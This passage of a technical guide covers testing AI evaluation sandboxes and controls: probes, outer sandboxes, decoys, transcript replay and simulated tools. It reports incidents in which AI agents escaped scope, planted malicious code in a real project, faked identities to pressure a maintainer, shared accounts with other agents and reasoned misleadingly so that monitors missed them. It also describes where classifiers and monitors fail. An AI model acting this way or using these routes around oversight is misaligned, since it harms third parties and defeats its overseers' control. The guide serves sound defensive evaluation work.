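A probe can also mislead on Hawk. One of Hawk's options is gVisor, a program that handles a sandbox's requests so that they don't go directly to the machine's kernel. METR's *Isolation Levels* warns that some system controls that are locked in an ordinary container appear open inside gVisor. These controls are imitations, so changing one doesn't affect the host. METR therefore advises evaluators to judge whether the agent reached the host, rather than whether it could see something that looked dangerous.

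Some Hawk sandboxes also accept a connection before the proxy has contacted the destination, so a scan reports every port as open. Evaluators can avoid counting these connections as access by requiring the random string from their own server.

Hawk doesn't allow Inspect's "local" option, so it can't provide an unsandboxed run for comparison. For a claim about internet access, a narrower comparison is better anyway. The evaluator can run the probe in a strict sandbox with no permitted hosts, then in the same kind of sandbox with access to one server. The other restrictions stay in place, although Hawk may add a proxy to carry the permitted traffic.

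In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can configure software to run properly on servers. An audit of the benchmark showed that an early configuration had exposed the grader's Docker socket to the agent's processes. The team replaced that configuration and now runs live isolation probes against every release. They say the sandbox is meant to prevent "accidental and opportunistic access", and do not claim that it would stop a hostile model from attacking the kernel.

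Ding and colleagues' setup shows why the launch path matters. The agent's sandbox could reach only listed software registries, through a proxy that logged every request. The grader then rebuilt the agent's submission in a fresh environment, and they disclose that these builds had unrestricted network access. Submissions can include Dockerfiles, which contain commands that run during the build. A connection test in the agent's shell would therefore have shown a restricted network, even though commands the agent wrote could later run with unrestricted access. The evaluator could check this route by submitting a Dockerfile that contains the same test.

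### When to probe

Running a paired comparison before and after the evaluation shows whether the sandbox was active at those two times. During the evaluation, the evaluator can't switch the sandbox off because an agent is inside it, but can repeat the probe with the sandbox on. If the sandboxed request fails, the evaluator can rule out a server failure by showing that an unrestricted machine elsewhere successfully requested the same random string at the same moment.

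How often to probe depends on how short a failure the evaluator wants to catch. If a restriction fails for w hours at a random time and the evaluator probes every d hours, the chance that at least one probe falls within the failure is w/d, or 1 if w is at least d. During a 20-hour run, probes every six hours have a 50% chance of catching a three-hour failure, and probes every three hours will catch it. Paired comparisons made only before and after the run would miss it.

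The evaluator also has to choose where to run these probes. Running them in the agent's own sandbox tests the right environment, but the agent might notice them or tamper with the result. A second sandbox started with the same settings avoids both problems, but it won't show whether the agent has changed the first one. Using both is probably best, with the outside server logging each request it receives. If a request from the agent's sandbox reaches that server, the network is open even if the probe's report indicates otherwise.

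Network logs can cover the time between probes if they are complete. METR describes Hawk's proxy log as "best effort" and warns that it can lose records, so an empty log doesn't prove there was no traffic. The evaluator can have each probe make a uniquely labelled request to a permitted host, then check that the request appears in the log. If several of these requests are missing, the log is too unreliable to support a claim about the whole run.

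OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work, and tripwires designed to reveal intruders. If a probe finds the network open, the evaluator should treat the sandbox's status as unknown since the last probe that found the network closed, unless the logs show when it opened.

### What to record

Another person should be able to tell from the evaluation report which of the five claims the evidence supports. The report should include:

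- the final settings that the platform applied, and who checked them
- the versions of the sandbox, its software image, the evaluation platform, the model and the probe
- the time of each probe, and the machine and account it ran from
- the complete probe reports from both arms, with the list of expected results written beforehand
- the network logs, including any known gaps
- any escape attempts, with the model used, the time allowed and whether it found a planted weakness

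Version numbers may not identify the software exactly. Ding and colleagues fix the versions of their base images but not the exact contents, so an image can change while keeping the same label. They also kept some older results that lack the digital fingerprints needed to tie them to particular task files, so those results need a separate check. A fingerprint of each image and settings file is easy to record at the time of the probe and difficult to reconstruct later.

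The claim should match the evidence. "The model had no internet access" covers every machine, credential and minute of the run, and few evaluators will have tested all of that. A more defensible statement would be: "From the agent's starting container, requests to our outside server failed before the run, every three hours during it and afterwards. The same request succeeded before and after the run when we removed the network restriction." An evaluator who had also tested the exercise's other machines and credentials could add them to the statement; otherwise, it should say they were untested, since Mythos 5 got out through them.

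## How can the run without the control be made safe?

An evaluator has to run the probe without the sandbox to learn what the sandbox does, and that run is the dangerous one. A capable agent may do something unplanned, which a fixed script rarely does. The more the sandbox restrains an agent, the more harm the agent can do without it.

In July 2026, AISI learned what agents may attempt with few restrictions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking-related activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source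 project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the virtual machines did not protect people on the internet. Willison (2026) was most surprised by the lack of network sandboxing, and found the attacks themselves "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were also off.

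### What the missing filters can explain

The incident report describes 122 runs with the filters off and none with them on, so nobody can calculate from these runs how many of the 19 actions the filters would have prevented.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs, so switching off the filters evidently doesn't make every model take unsanctioned actions.

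Faults in the prompt may also have led agents to take unsanctioned actions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended scope. The prompt also named several systems as out of scope but, according to OpenAI, did not explain how agents could and could not use the internet. These faults can't be the whole explanation, because some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

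The runs also affected each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A run without the control that has live internet access can therefore spoil later runs as well as harm other people.

### An outer sandbox around both arms

An evaluator can put both arms inside a second, outer sandbox that stays on throughout. The off arm then has the inner sandbox off and the outer one on. Here are some invented results for a script:

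| Attempt | Inner sandbox on | Inner sandbox off | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a planted file | denied | reached | The inner sandbox blocks it |
| Connect to the evaluator's server, inside the outer sandbox | denied | reached | The inner sandbox blocks it |
| Connect to example.com | denied | denied | Nothing about the inner sandbox |

However, the comparison measures only what the inner sandbox adds to the outer one. The third row can't show whether the inner sandbox would block the internet by itself, so the evaluator needs a server inside the outer sandbox. That row is still useful as a safety check. Before letting an agent in, the evaluator should run the script with the inner sandbox off and stop if example.com replies.

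The two sandboxes should not share a weakness. If both are containers on the same machine, one kernel flaw could defeat both, so a virtual machine is a better outer layer. The virtual machine's network rules matter just as much. By default, Anthropic wants a cyber evaluation to have only one outside connection, to the model's own API (the service through which programs send requests to the model), with the access keys kept outside the environment.

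AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. A local copy of common software packages would meet much of that need, provided it has no internet connection. The models in OpenAI's incident escaped through a package service that was connected to the internet. A sealed environment still changes the task for an agent that would normally search the web, so the result may not apply to agents with web access.

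A second layer is worthwhile because configuration mistakes are common. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none of these had compromised systems outside the sandbox.

The evaluator also needs a way to stop a run quickly. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, but its security team did not notice them until 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI then ended all the runs within an hour. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

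Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In a paired comparison, an automatic stop like this is another safety control, so it has to work the same way in both arms. The evaluator can end every run at the first forbidden attempt and compare how many runs reach that point in each arm. This is much safer than letting the agent continue, but it can't show whether the agent would give up after a refusal or look for another route.

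AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and redesigning its evaluations. AISI now holds that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

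### Decoys and the evaluator's own servers

A decoy is a harmless stand-in for something valuable. For example, the evaluator can plant a file containing a password that opens an empty account on their own server. If the agent prints the password, the evaluator knows that it read the file. If the agent logs in with the password, the server records the login in a log that the agent can't alter unless it breaks into the server.

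Using decoys makes an access probe only slightly less valid. The kernel treats a decoy key like a real one if the path, owner and permissions are the same. The path matters because a sandbox may block one folder by name, and a decoy in another folder wouldn't test that rule. The safest place for the decoy is the usual path on a disposable machine that has no real keys.

An agent is harder to fool with a simulation than a kernel is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) quotes Mythos 5 concluding from a security certificate that a simulated GitHub was the real one. It also quotes Claude Opus 5 considering whether a certificate that failed to verify would expose a simulation. An evaluator can't get a genuine certificate for github.com, but can easily get one for a domain they own. An invented company with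 its own registered domain may therefore be more convincing than a copy of a famous website. Registering the domain also prevents an agent from finding a real company at that address.

A decoy server doesn't stop an agent on the open internet from attacking a real one, so decoys for agents belong inside an outer sandbox. If a test needs a credential that works on a real service, the Australian guidance recommends giving it limited permissions and a short lifetime so that operators can revoke it quickly.

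### Replacing the agent with a script

An evaluator who only wants to know what the sandbox blocks can use a script instead of an agent in the unsandboxed run. The script can request one page from the evaluator's server, read one planted file and stop. It won't try a different approach if an attempt fails.

If the script reads a real login key with the sandbox off and prints the contents, anyone who sees the report can use the key. The script should print the random string from a planted file. For any real file, it should record only whether it could open the file.

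This substitute provides no evidence about an agent's choices, and it misses routes that nobody wrote into the script, such as the credentials that Mythos 5 used in Anthropic's incident.

### Replaying stored transcripts

If an evaluator already has transcripts from runs without a filter or monitor, they can apply the control to those transcripts and record what it would have flagged. This method, called replay, causes no new harm, and the pairing is exact because the control processes the same actions that the agent took without it.

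Replay works best for a monitor that only reads transcripts after a run, because the monitor doesn't affect the run and the transcript would have been the same with it in use. Replay works less well for a control that blocks actions. The agent would have received a refusal at the first blocked action, so the rest of the stored transcript describes events that might not have happened.

Anthropic replayed three of the four incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real systems during evaluations. The cyber classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. When Anthropic gave them only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, and a single flagged turn is enough to end a session.

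Three successes out of three are weak statistical evidence (the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is only 37%). A better reason to believe the result is that the classifiers block hacking exercises in general, so they would probably have stopped AISI's agents early too. But many of the flagged turns came before the models reached the internet, when they were doing what the evaluator had asked, so the replay doesn't show that the classifiers can tell an unauthorised attack from an authorised one. An evaluator should also replay harmless transcripts to learn how much ordinary work the control would stop.

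Anthropic also replayed the incidents with the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. When it denies one, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. Anthropic found that this classifier would have caught two of the three incidents. It then had the models continue from some of the denials, in a limited number of tests:

| Model in the incident | Actions denied | What the model did after a denial |
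|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action and was blocked again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking but kept gathering information |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

The percentages come from replay. Anthropic had to generate new behaviour for the last column because replay could not have produced it. The percentages are not forecasts of how many actions auto mode would deny in a live run.

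Auto mode asks the user for a decision after three denials in a row. If denials occurred at random, the chance of any three consecutive actions all being denied would be 0.66³ ≈ 29% for Mythos 5, 17% for Opus 4.7 and 0.03% for the internal research model. Real denials probably come in clusters, but a user would still have been much less likely to hear about the internal model's attack. Anthropic suggests that auto mode missed most of that attack because it looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

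Anthropic's new offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident unless it read the transcript without the model's misleading reasoning. By contrast, the monitor flagged the internal research model's attack only because the model had noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. It did not flag the actions or their results by themselves. Replay makes it easy to test a monitor on the same transcripts with and without the reasoning, and these two cases suggest using both versions.

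Anthropic reports that its newest live monitors catch all these behaviours reliably. But it built them after the incidents, so they still need testing on new transcripts.

The evaluator can replay a sandbox to a lesser extent. This involves taking the commands from an unsandboxed run and executing them in a fresh sandbox, inside a sealed outer one, until the inner sandbox refuses one.

### Simulating the tools

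In a simulation, the agent issues commands as usual, but no computer runs them. Another language model writes the output that each command might have produced. The agent can try to upload malicious code or deceive a maintainer without affecting anything outside the transcript.

Anthropic used this method to recreate features of the incidents. One scenario was a hacking exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if, for example, the model faked an identity, planted malicious code or broke into a third party's system. Another scenario gave models ordinary software tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

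| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the simulated sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |

Mythos 5 did much worse than the two later models in both scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of the four models in one scenario and the highest in the other, so a model's result on one simulated task is a poor guide to its result on another.

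Anthropic urges caution about the absolute rates. The model that ran the simulation was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Nobody knows how often an impossible task with unclear permissions comes up in real use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the agent had in some way correctly treated the situation as fake.

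Järviniemi and colleagues built a similar test with 100 simulated scenarios and the filters off for every model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are far below Anthropic's 31% and 33%, at least partly because AISI counted a narrower kind of action. Mythos 5 was the worst of the three in both tests, and that result is more reliable than any individual percentage.

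Some models also detect the simulation. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated. The rate was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their analysis of the original incident. An evaluator should measure this rate in a small pilot before relying on simulated tools.

A more basic limit of testing a sandbox in simulation is that the simulation contains no real sandbox. When the agent tries to read a forbidden file, the simulating model generates the result, which may or may not be "permission denied". The comparison can therefore show how an agent responds to refusals, but not whether a real sandbox would block the attempt.

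The simulating model can also invent obstacles unrelated to the sandbox. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in AISI's test, its reasoning mostly referred to practical barriers, such as blocked email or a failed CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated users). If the simulating model invented more such barriers in one arm, the evaluator might attribute the difference to the sandbox. Both arms should therefore have the same written rules for everything except the sandbox.

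If no model misbehaves in a simulation, the evaluator needs to know whether the scenario could have provoked misbehaviour. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of OpenAI's incident, and none of its production models attacked the imitation Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks it could cheat at served as a positive control, and it attacked the imitation in 38% of runs.

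Asking an agent what it would do is even safer, but it is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues used simulated tools to resume the attack from AISI's incident, after adding 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every sample when allowed to continue the task.

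### Choosing a substitute

The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know and on the worst thing that could happen in the off arm.

| Question | Worst plausible harm | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sandbox block this item? | Little, if the script uses only planted files and the evaluator's server | The script, in both arms |
| Would a filter or monitor have flagged past behaviour? | None beyond the original runs | Replay, with harmless transcripts included |
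| Does the control change what an agent does? | Damage to a disposable machine | The real agent with decoys, inside an outer sandbox |
| Does the control change what an agent does? | Harm to other people if the outer sandbox fails | Simulated tools, with the same rules in both arms |

To choose between the last two rows, the evaluator should assume that the agent will use everything it can reach, and check whether the outer sandbox has withstood a serious escape test by a model at least as capable as the agent. The answer can change with each new model. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

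If the task needs the live internet and a simulation would be too unrealistic, the evaluator should skip the run without the control. They can still report what the agent attempted with the control on, but not how much the control changed its behaviour.
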